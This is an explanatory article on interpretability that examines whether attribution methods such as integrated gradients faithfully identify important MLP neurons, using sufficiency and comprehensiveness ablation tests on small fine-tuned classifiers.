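# Testing neuron attributions for faithfulness: sufficiency and comprehensiveness of a few MLP neurons

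## MLP neurons and faithful explanations

Neuron attribution explains a language model's prediction by giving each neuron a score that estimates how much it contributed. The top-ranked neurons serve as the explanation. These rankings can be wrong, so researchers check them with two tests. In a sufficiency test, they keep the top neurons, switch off the rest, and see whether the prediction stays the same. In a comprehensiveness test, they switch off only the top neurons and see whether the prediction changes.

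In *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) ran both of these intuitive tests on three small language models, with puzzling results. The models kept most of their predictions with only one neuron left on, and a randomly chosen neuron did about as well as the top-ranked one. Understanding these results requires some background, first on what a neuron is and what happens around it, then on what makes an explanation faithful.

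### The transformer block

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called its embedding. It then updates these vectors in a series of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. The attention layer moves information between token positions. In "The dog barked because it was hungry", for example, attention can bring information about the dog to the position of "it". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which many papers call the feed-forward network (FFN), processes each position separately, so it can use information about other words only after attention has brought that information to the position.

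Both layers work by addition. If x is the vector at one position as it enters the block, then

h = x + Attention(x, vectors at other positions)

x′ = h + MLP(h)

and x′ goes on to the next block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. The stream does no processing of its own. It is, however, the only channel between the parts of the model, a point that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. And what a layer adds to the stream stays there unless some later layer adds a vector that cancels it.

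After the last block the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix, the unembedding, which yields a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A model that researchers have fine-tuned as a classifier has a matrix with one score per label in that place. Since multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding up, each logit is itself a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out with one term for the embedding, one for each attention head (the parallel units of an attention layer) and one for each MLP layer. These terms are only the direct contributions. An early layer also affects the output by changing what later layers have to work with, and that effect sits inside the later layers' terms. (The formulas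 here leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each layer.)

### Neurons, keys and values

Inside the MLP layer there are two matrices with a simple function between them:

MLP(h) = f(hW₁)W₂

The first matrix, W₁, maps h to a longer vector, typically four times as long, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The function f then acts on each coordinate separately. A common choice for f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second matrix, W₂, maps the result back to the width of the stream. A neuron is one coordinate of f(hW₁), and its value at a given token position is its activation. BERT-base has 12 blocks with 3,072 neurons each, for a total of 36,864 neurons.

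Some authors use "neuron" for any coordinate of any vector in the network, but there is a reason to use the term more narrowly. Without f, one could rotate the middle vector in any way, build the reverse rotation into W₂, and get the same output, so no single coordinate would have a particular meaning. Because f acts on each coordinate separately, such a rotation would generally change the output. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that neurons are more likely than other coordinates to be meaningful individually. That makes them a sensible place to look, though it doesn't guarantee that there is anything to find. The definition also works for newer models, whose MLP layers multiply two projections of h coordinate by coordinate before mapping back down. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) defines neurons as the coordinates of that product.

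The MLP formula has a second reading, which Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, made popular. Take the i-th column of W₁ and call it a key, kᵢ. Take the i-th row of W₂ and call it a value, vᵢ. The activation of neuron i is nᵢ = f(h·kᵢ), which measures how well the input matches the key, and the output of the layer is

MLP(h) = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + … + nₘvₘ

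Each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Suppose the stream is two numbers wide, with h = (1.0, 0.5), and the layer has three neurons with activations 2, 0 and 0.1 and value vectors (1, 0), (5, 5) and (0, −3). The first neuron adds (2, 0). The second has the largest value vector but adds nothing, because its activation is zero. The third adds (0, −0.3). The stream leaves the layer as (3.0, 0.2). If we set the first neuron's activation to zero, the stream leaves as (1.0, 0.2). Replacing an activation with a fixed value is called ablation.

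To see whether the keys respond to recognisable patterns, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and gave graduate students the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. The patterns were mostly shallow in the lower layers (fragments that end in the word "substitutes") and more often about topic in the upper layers (fragments about television shows). The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and measured how often its top word was the word that actually followed the key's best-matching fragment. The rate was close to zero in the lower layers and reached about 3.5% in the upper ones, which is low but thousands of times better than chance.

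How the neurons combine matters more for the two tests. For a typical input, between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active. In every layer, the layer's top-ranked word differed from the top-ranked word of every one of its neurons in at least 68% of cases. The output of an MLP layer is therefore usually a combination of hundreds of vectors, and anyone who explains a prediction by a few neurons has to show that those few matter more than the rest.

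### The knowledge-neuron hypothesis

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, hypothesized that MLP layers store factual knowledge and that a few "knowledge neurons" express each fact. To find these neurons, they gave BERT sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and scored every neuron with a method based on integrated gradients. They kept the high-scoring neurons that recurred across differently worded prompts for the same fact. This left about four neurons per fact, but that number partly reflects the cut-off, which they adjusted until the average lay between two and five.

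The effect of the neurons is better evidence than their number. When Dai and colleagues set them to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell by 29% on average, and when they doubled the activations, it rose by 31%. Zeroing neurons picked only for being highly active lowered it by just 1.5%. The method therefore found neurons that affect the probability, but these averages don't show whether the effect is large enough to change the model's answer. An answer that starts at a probability of 0.60 and loses 29% of it still has 0.43, and may well remain the most likely.

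*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that changing the activations of knowledge neurons shifted the probabilities of answers but had only a limited effect on which answer the model gave. Niu and colleagues also applied the same search method to grammar and found, in BERT, one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". If the method finds neurons for the plural as readily as for the capital of Ireland, it is hard to see why what it finds should count as knowledge. They call the thesis "at best, an oversimplification" and think that MLP layers hold patterns of token expression instead. The name is still used, but it is safest to read "knowledge neuron" as a label for a neuron that an attribution method has picked out, not as a claim about where the model stores facts.

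### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process by which the model reached its prediction. For example, a neuron that responds to sentences about Dublin is a plausible explanation of the answer "Dublin", but the model may not have used that neuron to produce the answer.

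They illustrate the gap with an imaginary system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, since sensible-looking highlights would tell them when to trust the model. But the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works, so a good score in a study of user performance would not be evidence of faithfulness.

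A test of faithfulness has to compare the model with itself, before and after some intervention. It should not rely on human judgement of the explanation, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's process would not need the explanation. It should not rely on the correct answers either, because a faithful explanation is as good when the model is wrong as when it is right. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees. Every explanation leaves things out, so a critic can nearly always find some input on which it fails. They think it more useful to ask how faithful a method is, and on which models and tasks.

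### Deleting words

The sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests are interventions of the required kind, and they began with words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built on earlier proposals and gave the tests the form that most later work uses. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which human annotators marked the rationale for each answer, meaning the snippets of text that support it. An explanation method picks out a rationale of its own, r, from the input x. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the label it predicted for the full input. Then

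comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Suppose a model reads the review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb" and gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.90. One explanation picks the word "superb". Without that word the probability drops to 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.50. With that word alone it is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. Another explanation picks "plot". Without "plot" the probability rises to 0.92, so comprehensiveness is −0.02. With "plot" alone it is 0.50, so sufficiency is 0.40. The first explanation is better on both measures, because a good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score.

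Many methods score every word but don't specify how many words count as the rationale. For these methods, DeYoung and colleagues either took as many top-scoring words as human rationales contain on average, or repeated the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. They also ran the test with random scores. The averaged results for movie reviews are below.

| Source of the word scores | Agreement with human rationales (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
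|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results. Its rationales resemble human ones much less than attention's do, but they score better on comprehensiveness and slightly better on sufficiency. More plausible rationales can therefore be less faithful.

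Readers need the random row to tell how well the other methods did. On movie reviews, every method comfortably beats random scores. On a dataset of commonsense questions, attention scored 0.080 for comprehensiveness, against 0.072 for random scores. On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, attention did worse on sufficiency than random scores did (0.583 against 0.487).

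*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compared six measures that work by deleting words, counting how often each rated a real explanation as more faithful than a random one. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best. The comparison assumes that real explanations are usually more faithful than random ones, which is reasonable for words but is the question still to be settled for neurons.

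Removing words also produces text unlike what the model saw in training, so the model may change its prediction because the input is odd, regardless of what the missing words meant. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, cite evidence that the two tests therefore favour methods that work by altering the input. LIME is one of these methods, so its lead in the table is weaker evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg note, without endorsing the assumption, that tests of this kind also assume the parts of an input contribute independently of each other.

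### Deleting neurons

Yu and colleagues apply the two tests to neurons by setting activations to zero, whereas DeYoung and colleagues deleted words. Yu and colleagues also report the share of predictions that stay the same instead of a difference in probability. This reverses how the scores are read, so a good set of neurons has a high sufficiency score and a low comprehensiveness score.

The larger change is in what remains after the deletion. A model with every MLP neuron removed still has the whole review to work with, whereas a model given a review with every word removed has only its general leaning towards one label or the other. Without the neurons, the model still embeds each token, the attention layers still carry information between positions, and the unembedding matrix still turns the residual stream into scores. Elhage and colleagues note that even the direct path from embedding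 to unembedding, which bypasses all the layers, helps a model with common word pairs, so that it can predict "Obama" after "Barack" with little help from the layers.

Ablating a neuron in an early block also changes the outputs of later layers, because they compute those outputs from the altered residual stream. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) points out that an MLP layer adds its output to an existing representation, which makes it hard to credit a model's behaviour to single neurons.

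Suppose a classifier takes the output of the earlier toy layer, (3.0, 0.2), and chooses label A if the first number is larger and label B if the second is. It chooses A. With all three neurons set to zero, the stream passes through the layer unchanged as (1.0, 0.5), and the classifier still chooses A.

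## How attribution methods rank neurons

The most direct way to measure what a neuron contributed is to set its activation to zero, run the model again and see how far the probability of the answer falls. For BERT-base, this takes 36,864 runs per prompt, one for each neuron. Most attribution methods use gradients to get a similar number with less computation. The gradient for a neuron is the rate at which the answer's probability changes when the neuron's activation increases slightly. One backward pass, a computation that runs through the model in reverse, gives this rate for every neuron at once.

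The simplest gradient score multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the probability with respect to that activation. If the probability were a linear function of the activation, this product would equal the drop in probability from setting the neuron to zero. The function is usually nonlinear, so the gradient at the actual activation can be a poor guide to how the probability changes as the activation goes to zero.

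### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues developed in 2017 for the inputs of a network, deals with the bend by taking gradients along the whole way. Dai and colleagues adapted it to neurons. Let w̄ be the neuron's actual activation, and let P(w) be the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the value w. The score is

score = w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

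As α goes from 0 to 1, the neuron's activation moves from zero to its actual value, and the integral adds up the gradients along the way. By the chain rule, w̄ × P′(αw̄) is the rate at which P(αw̄) changes with α, so the whole expression equals P(w̄) − P(0). The exact score of a single neuron is therefore the probability lost when that neuron is set to zero while the rest of the model runs as usual.

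Since a computer can't take infinitely many gradients, Dai and colleagues take 20 and use a Riemann sum:

score ≈ (w̄/20) × [P′(w̄/20) + P′(2w̄/20) + … + P′(w̄)]

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, and the answer has a probability of 0.10 when the neuron is set to zero. As the activation grows, the probability rises at a rate of 1 until it saturates at 0.85, when the activation is 0.75. The gradient at the actual activation is therefore zero, and so is the simple score, although setting the neuron to zero would lower the probability by 0.75. The Riemann sum for integrated gradients takes gradients at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2.0. The first seven are 1 and the other thirteen are 0, which gives a score of 2/20 × 7 = 0.70. This is 0.05 too low because the sum uses only 20 steps. A second neuron with an activation of 2 and a constant gradient of 0.02 scores 0.04 by either method. The simple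 score wrongly ranks this neuron above the first, an error that integrated gradients avoids.

Taken literally, the procedure uses 20 gradient computations to estimate a number that one extra run of the model would give exactly. It reduces computation only if many neurons are scaled from zero to their actual values together, so that each backward pass serves all of them. Dai and colleagues report 13.3 seconds per fact with nine prompts. Scaling every neuron separately would require more than 6.6 million gradient computations in that time, so they presumably scaled neurons together, in which case a neuron's score is no longer the effect of zeroing it alone. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe several versions of the method for internal units. Some scale the model's input and others scale the unit itself, and they warn that such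 versions may not keep the properties that justified the original.

### From scores to a short list

Dai and colleagues score the neurons at the position where BERT predicts the missing word. For each prompt, they keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score. If the top neuron scores 0.30, the cut-off is 0.06. As long as the top score is positive, a relative cut-off always keeps at least one neuron, even if no neuron has much effect on the prediction.

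Some of the neurons that pass may respond to the prompt's wording or syntax, so the next step compares paraphrases. For example, one relation has the templates "[X] is affiliated with [Y]" and "[X] belongs to the organization of [Y]". Relations have between eight and nine templates on average. A neuron stays on the list if it passes the cut-off in more than a certain share of a fact's prompts. That share starts at 70%, or at least seven of nine prompts, and changes in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons for the relation reaches the target of two to five.

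The filter relies on the paraphrases having nothing relevant in common except the fact. But every paraphrase about the capital of Ireland mentions Ireland and calls for the name of a city, so a neuron that responds to either of these can pass the filter. The overlaps between facts suggest that some do. On average, two facts with the same relation share 1.23 of their roughly four neurons, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. A neuron shared by the facts about Dublin and Paris is more likely to relate to capitals in general than to Ireland.

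Yu and colleagues use the same formula for their faithfulness tests, but they rank the neurons separately for each test instance and take a fixed number from the top. Their lists can therefore include neurons that a comparison across paraphrases would remove.

### Scores that need no gradient

The score that takes the least compute is the activation itself, which Dai and colleagues used as a baseline. They applied the same cut-off and filter to it and got lists of about the same length but with quite different neurons.

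| | Integrated gradients | Raw activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Average activation on prompts that express the fact | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Average activation on random prompts | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The neurons in the right-hand column are active on almost any text, and about half of them recur for unrelated facts. Raw activation doesn't reflect whether a neuron's value vector favours "Dublin" or some other word.

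Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, take the direction of the vector into account. (This is Zeping Yu, not the Haeun Yu of the faithfulness tests.) Let h be the residual stream as it enters an MLP layer, and let neuron i add nᵢvᵢ to it. Their score is

score = log p(answer | h + nᵢvᵢ) − log p(answer | h)

where p(answer | h) is the probability the answer would get if the model stopped at this point and multiplied h by the unembedding matrix. The method needs only the vectors from one forward pass, an ordinary run of the model from input to output.

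These methods compare probabilities instead of measuring how much a neuron adds to the answer's logit, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For example, suppose the residual stream gives the words in a four-word vocabulary logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the answer is the first word, with a probability of 0.03. A neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 to these logits raises the answer's probability to 0.20. A neuron that adds 6, 4, 4 and 4 also raises it to 0.20, although it adds twice as much to the answer's logit.

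Using the logarithm also changes which neurons rank highest. When Yu and Ananiadou scored the neurons of Llama-7B by the plain increase in probability, the top neurons all came from the last nine layers (23 to 31). With the logarithm, the top neurons came from layers 17 to 31. This is probably because the answer still has a very small probability in the middle layers, so a neuron there can multiply it by ten and barely change it in absolute terms.

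One paper compared its attribution score with seven others that take equally little compute, including raw activation. Removing the neurons its score ranked highest did the most damage to the correct answer. The comparison did not include integrated gradients, so it remains open whether that method ranks neurons better than the paper's score.

The score measures only what a neuron adds directly to the answer, so it can miss an early neuron that matters because it activates a later one. Yu and Ananiadou call the later neurons value neurons and the ones that activate them query neurons, and they score query neurons separately. A neuron gets a high score as a query neuron if its value vector has a large inner product with the key of a value neuron, since that product is its contribution to the value neuron's input.

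### Neurons taken from training examples

Yu and colleagues test two more rankings, which start from the training data. Instance attribution explains a prediction by the training examples that influenced it most, and Yu and colleagues wanted to compare this kind of explanation with neuron attribution. They measure influence in two ways, both of which use the gradient of the loss (the quantity that training reduces) with respect to the model's weights:

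gradient similarity = ∇L(test) · ∇L(train)

influence function = −∇L(test) · H⁻¹∇L(train)

Gradient similarity is high when a training step on one example would also reduce the loss on the other. The influence function estimates how the loss on the test instance would change if the training example had counted slightly more. Computing it requires H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. To save computation, Yu and colleagues use only the weights of the final classification layer.

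To get from training examples to neurons, Yu and colleagues take the most influential examples for a test instance, run integrated gradients on each one, and keep only its top neuron. A list of 100 neurons therefore comes from 100 training examples. They call the results IF-Neurons when the examples come from the influence function and GD-Neurons when they come from gradient similarity.

This method explains a prediction indirectly, without measuring how active the neurons are on the test instance, so it works only if the model treats the test instance much like the training examples. It also relies on very few influential examples. For BLOOM-560m, one of the three models, Yu and colleagues collected the ten most influential training examples for every test instance of MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Only 30 of the 10,000 training examples appeared in these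 lists. With lists of ten, the method could therefore select at most 30 different neurons for the entire test set, however much the instances differed. Most IF-Neurons are also among the neurons that integrated gradients finds directly on the test instances, so the two rankings are not independent.

### RelP

RelP is a newer gradient method, to which Jafari and colleagues gave its name in 2025. It keeps the single backward pass of the simple score and changes what the pass goes through. Arora and colleagues, who developed it at the same time, apply it to individual MLP neurons. The forward pass runs as usual. For the backward pass, they treat certain quantities as constants, frozen at the values they had on this input:

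- In layer normalisation, they freeze the number by which the model divides the vector.
- SiLU, the activation function in Llama's MLP layers, multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. They freeze the factor.
- In attention, they freeze the weights that determine how much each position takes from the others, so that only the content it takes can vary.

Most of the nonlinearities are now gone. Where a function is linear, the gradient is the same at each of the 20 steps, so computing it once gives the same result as integrated gradients.

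The remaining nonlinearity is in newer, gated MLP layers, which multiply two projections of the residual stream. Suppose the projections are 3 and 2, so their product is 6. The gradient is 2 with respect to the first projection and 3 with respect to the second. Multiplying each gradient by its own projection gives 6 + 6 = 12, twice the actual output. RelP therefore halves the gradient at every such multiplication (the half rule), which gives 3 + 3 = 6 and keeps the total attribution the same from layer to layer. Without the half rule, the attribution along a path would double at every gated layer, so a path through five of them would get 32 times the correct attribution.

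In the experiments of Arora and colleagues, RelP usually gave better circuits than integrated gradients, and it took one backward pass instead of ten. However, RelP's scores describe a simplified model in which the attention weights are frozen, so they miss any effect a neuron has by making a later attention head attend to a different word. Arora and colleagues run their final tests on the original model, where the attention weights can change.

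### Important neurons that gradients miss

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for neurons and attention components that matter but get a low gradient score. They used pairs of prompts, such as one about which country Barcelona is in and another about which country Beijing is in. To measure a component's true effect, they replaced its activation on the first prompt with its activation on the second and reran the model. Attribution patching (AtP) estimates this effect by multiplying a single gradient by the difference between the two activations.

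They found two common kinds of failure. One is saturation, as in the example of the neuron with activation 2. It mostly affects the keys and queries of attention heads, the vectors that determine the attention weights. When a head already gives nearly all its weight to one position, changing a key slightly makes no difference, but replacing it entirely may move the weight elsewhere.

MLP neurons are affected more by cancellation between their direct effect on the output and their indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a true total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value, and the neuron falls far down the ranking. Kramár and colleagues examined three of the worst cases in Pythia-12B. In two of them the direct effect was 5 and 12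 times as large as the total, which fits this account. The third neuron had no direct effect, so if cancellation was the cause, it must have been between indirect routes.

Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for every layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer that carries much of the indirect effect keeps it from cancelling the direct effect. The remedy matters less when a score averages over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. Yu and colleagues rank neurons separately for each test instance, so their rankings don't benefit from this averaging.

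Researchers can easily catch a neuron that scores too high by ablating it. Finding neurons that score too low would mean checking all the others, and Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They suggest intervening on random subsets of the remaining neurons instead, which puts a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

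These problems affect scores computed from a single gradient. Integrated gradients avoids them when it scales one neuron at a time, because the neuron's score then equals the true effect of zeroing it, apart from the error from approximating the integral in 20 steps.

### Why the scores need not add up

Scores that are accurate for each neuron alone can still be wrong about a group. Suppose neurons a and b both have an activation of 1, and the model's support for the answer is the smaller of a + b and 1. Zeroing either neuron alone changes nothing, because the other is enough, so both get a score of 0. But zeroing both removes all the support. If the support is instead the product a × b, zeroing either neuron removes all of it, so each gets a score of 1. The scores sum to 2, but zeroing both neurons reduces the support by only 1.

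Kramár and colleagues describe such cases with a simple model:

effect of a group = sum of the single effects + sum of the interactions between pairs

The interaction is +1 for the neurons that can replace each other and −1 for the product. A ranking of single neurons leaves out these interactions. Measuring them all is hardly possible, since the neurons of BERT-base form about 680 million pairs, and real neurons may also interact in groups of three or more.

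Scaling the neurons together, as Dai and colleagues presumably did, divides the interaction among them. In the first case, a and b rise together from 0 to 1, and the support grows until both reach 0.5. Each neuron therefore gets a score of 0.5, and the scores now add up to the joint effect of 1. But zeroing a alone still does nothing, so a score of 0.5 is a poor guide to how the prediction will change when only that neuron is removed.

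The log-probability score has the same problem, although Yu and Ananiadou chose the logarithm partly to make scores roughly additive. In their four-word vocabulary, a neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 to the logits scores 1.81, but two such neurons together score 3.00 rather than the sum, 3.62. The plain increase in probability is even less additive, since each neuron alone adds 0.16 and the two together add 0.61. The 100 neurons with the highest scores may therefore not be the 100 that matter most as a group, and measuring their joint effect requires intervening on all of them at once.

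## Sufficiency: keeping only the top neurons

The sufficiency test turns off almost all the neurons at once, leaving on only the top-ranked ones. If the model still gives the same label, Yu and colleagues call the top-ranked neurons sufficient.

### The test step by step

For each instance in the test set, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the instance and record the label it gives.
2. Score every MLP neuron for this prediction with an attribution method, and rank the neurons by score.
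3. Select the top r neurons. Yu and colleagues use r = 1.
4. Set all the other MLP neurons to zero and run the model on the same instance again.
5. Compare the two labels. If they match, the selected neurons pass on this instance.

The preservation rate is the share of test instances that pass. As a baseline, Yu and colleagues run the same test with a randomly chosen neuron in place of the top-ranked one. They average their results over three runs with different random seeds.

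Because the test compares labels, the result depends on how close the decision was. Suppose a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and it gives "entailment" a probability of 0.70, "neutral" 0.20 and "contradiction" 0.10. With one neuron left, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The neuron passes, although the model has lost most of its confidence. On another pair of sentences, the probabilities go from 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11 to 0.44, 0.45 and 0.11. The neuron fails, although the probabilities have barely changed. The original test for words measures the drop in probability, so the first case would score much worse than the second. Work on input words still measures sufficiency this way. For example, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the change in the model's confidence when only the top 10% to 50% of tokens remain.

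The sufficiency test also measures something different from the ranking, so even a perfectly accurate score may not predict which neuron will pass. Ideally, a neuron's integrated-gradients score is the probability lost when only that neuron is set to zero. The sufficiency test instead keeps that neuron and sets all the others to zero. This may also change the neuron's own activation, since the residual stream it reads now lacks the output of the earlier MLP layers. For example, a neuron in the tenth block may rank first because the first nine blocks wrote something that matches its key, and it may be inactive once those blocks' neurons are set to zero.

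Yu and colleagues write that they suppressed all neurons "within the MLP layer except one", but they don't specify the token positions at which they set neurons to zero. By default, *knowledge-neurons*, an open-source toolkit that extends the method of Dai and colleagues to GPT-style models, works only at the last position. If Yu and colleagues did the same, the MLP layers ran as usual at every earlier position, and attention could carry their results to the last one. That would be a much milder intervention than zeroing the neurons at every position.

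### Models and tasks

The three models are OPT-125m, Pythia-410m and BLOOM-560m, whose names give their approximate sizes in millions of parameters. All three are autoregressive, meaning they were originally trained to predict the next token. OPT-125m has 36,864 MLP neurons, the same number as BERT-base, and the other two have 98,304 each. These were small models even in 2024. Yu and colleagues say they left out very large models because of limited computing resources.

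To turn the models into classifiers, they added a classification layer that reads the vector at the last token. They then fine-tuned each model separately on three tasks, for five epochs (passes through the training data), and kept the version that did best on held-out data.

In MNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Yu and colleagues trained on 10,000 of the roughly 393,000 available pairs.

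AVeriTeC (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is a fact-checking task with 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators broke down the evidence for each claim into questions and answers. The model reads the claim with this evidence and chooses one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, or not enough evidence.

For *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018), crowd workers wrote questions with five candidate answers. One question asks where on a river you could catch water in a cup, and the candidates are a waterfall (the correct answer), a bridge, a valley, a pebble and a mountain. The model reads the question with one candidate at a time, scores each combination, and chooses the candidate with the highest score.

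The table shows each model's accuracy on the test data before any ablation, and the accuracy a model could reach without reading the input.

| | AVeriTeC | MNLI | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| BLOOM-560m | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Best guess without the input | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The guess for AVeriTeC is "refuted", which is the correct verdict for 61% of the claims in the development set. Schlichtkrull and colleagues explain that fact-checkers tend to pick false or misleading claims. MNLI is balanced across its three labels, according to *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017), so always giving the same answer would be right about a third of the time. On CommonsenseQA, Talmor and colleagues measured a human accuracy of 88.9%, against 55.9% for the best model they tried. The three classifiers have learned something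 about each task, but they make many mistakes.

### One neuron left

With a single MLP neuron left on, the models kept the following percentages of their predictions.

| Model | Neuron kept | AVeriTeC | MNLI | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | Top-ranked | 88.00 | 88.80 | 81.90 |
| OPT-125m | Random | 87.00 | 88.77 | 81.93 |
| Pythia-410m | Top-ranked | 77.60 | 86.21 | 65.27 |
| Pythia-410m | Random | 77.80 | 86.23 | 65.30 |
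| BLOOM-560m | Top-ranked | 70.60 | 82.42 | 76.00 |
| BLOOM-560m | Random | 69.80 | 82.31 | 75.92 |

Keeping only the top-ranked neuron preserves more predictions than keeping only a random one in five of the nine comparisons and fewer in the other four, and the difference is never more than one percentage point. So although OPT-125m gives the same verdict on 88% of claims with only the top-ranked of its 36,864 neurons, this is weak evidence that integrated gradients found the neuron that matters.

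Yu and colleagues attribute the surviving predictions to the attention layers, which the ablation leaves in place. But it helps to clarify what the percentages measure before looking for a cause.

### Preserved predictions and correct predictions

The preservation rate measures how often the model keeps its original verdict, whether or not that verdict is right, so a rate of 88% doesn't determine accuracy. OPT-125m has an accuracy of 72% on AVeriTeC, which means it gets 360 out of 500 claims right. With only the top neuron left, it changes its verdict on 12% of the 500 claims, or 60. Its accuracy falls to 60% (300 claims) if all 60 original verdicts were right, and rises to 84% (420 claims) if all 60 were wrong and the new ones are right. Changing one wrong verdict to another doesn't affect accuracy, so anything between 60% and 84% is possible.

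The range of possible accuracies after the ablation widens as more answers change. Pythia-410m has an accuracy of 44% on CommonsenseQA and changes about 35% of its answers, so its accuracy after the ablation could be anywhere from 9% to 79%. Yu and colleagues report no accuracies for the ablated models. They write that the models "still perform astonishingly well" with one neuron, but the rates of changed answers show only that the ablated models mostly agree with the intact ones, including on their mistakes. This agreement is the right thing to measure in a test of faithfulness.

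A high preservation rate doesn't show that the ablated model still uses the input. Suppose the ablated model labels every claim "refuted". If the intact model labeled 70% of the claims "refuted", the preservation rate would be 70%, even though the ablated model ignores the claims.

The published accuracies make it possible to check where this could have happened. If the ablated model always gives the label L, the preservation rate is the share of instances that the intact model labelled L. The intact model's correct answers then include at most all the instances whose true label is L, plus all the instances to which it gave some other label. Therefore

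accuracy of the intact model ≤ share of instances whose true label is L + (1 − preservation rate)

For OPT-125m on MNLI, the right-hand side is 0.33 + 0.11 = 0.44. The intact model's accuracy was 0.70, so with only one MLP neuron left, the model can't have given the same label to every sentence pair. The same is true of the other two models on MNLI, where the right-hand sides are 0.47 and 0.51 and the intact models' accuracies are 0.63 and 0.72.

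The argument fails on AVeriTeC because "refuted" is so common. The limit is 0.83 for Pythia-410m and 0.90 for BLOOM-560m, well above their accuracies of 0.70 and 0.72. Both models could have answered "refuted" to every claim after the ablation and still produced the rates in the table. This is only just possible for OPT-125m, which has a limit of 0.73 and an accuracy of 0.72.

CommonsenseQA has no such default label, since the model scores each candidate separately. Choosing at random among the five candidates would match the model's earlier choice about a fifth of the time, far below the 65% to 82% in the table. With only the top neurons kept, the model could still be favouring certain words among the candidates regardless of the question.

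### How many instances a gap represents

The largest lead for the top neuron is one percentage point, for OPT-125m on AVeriTeC. How much that lead matters depends on the size of the test set. Yu and colleagues don't state the test set sizes, but their results narrow the range of possible sizes.

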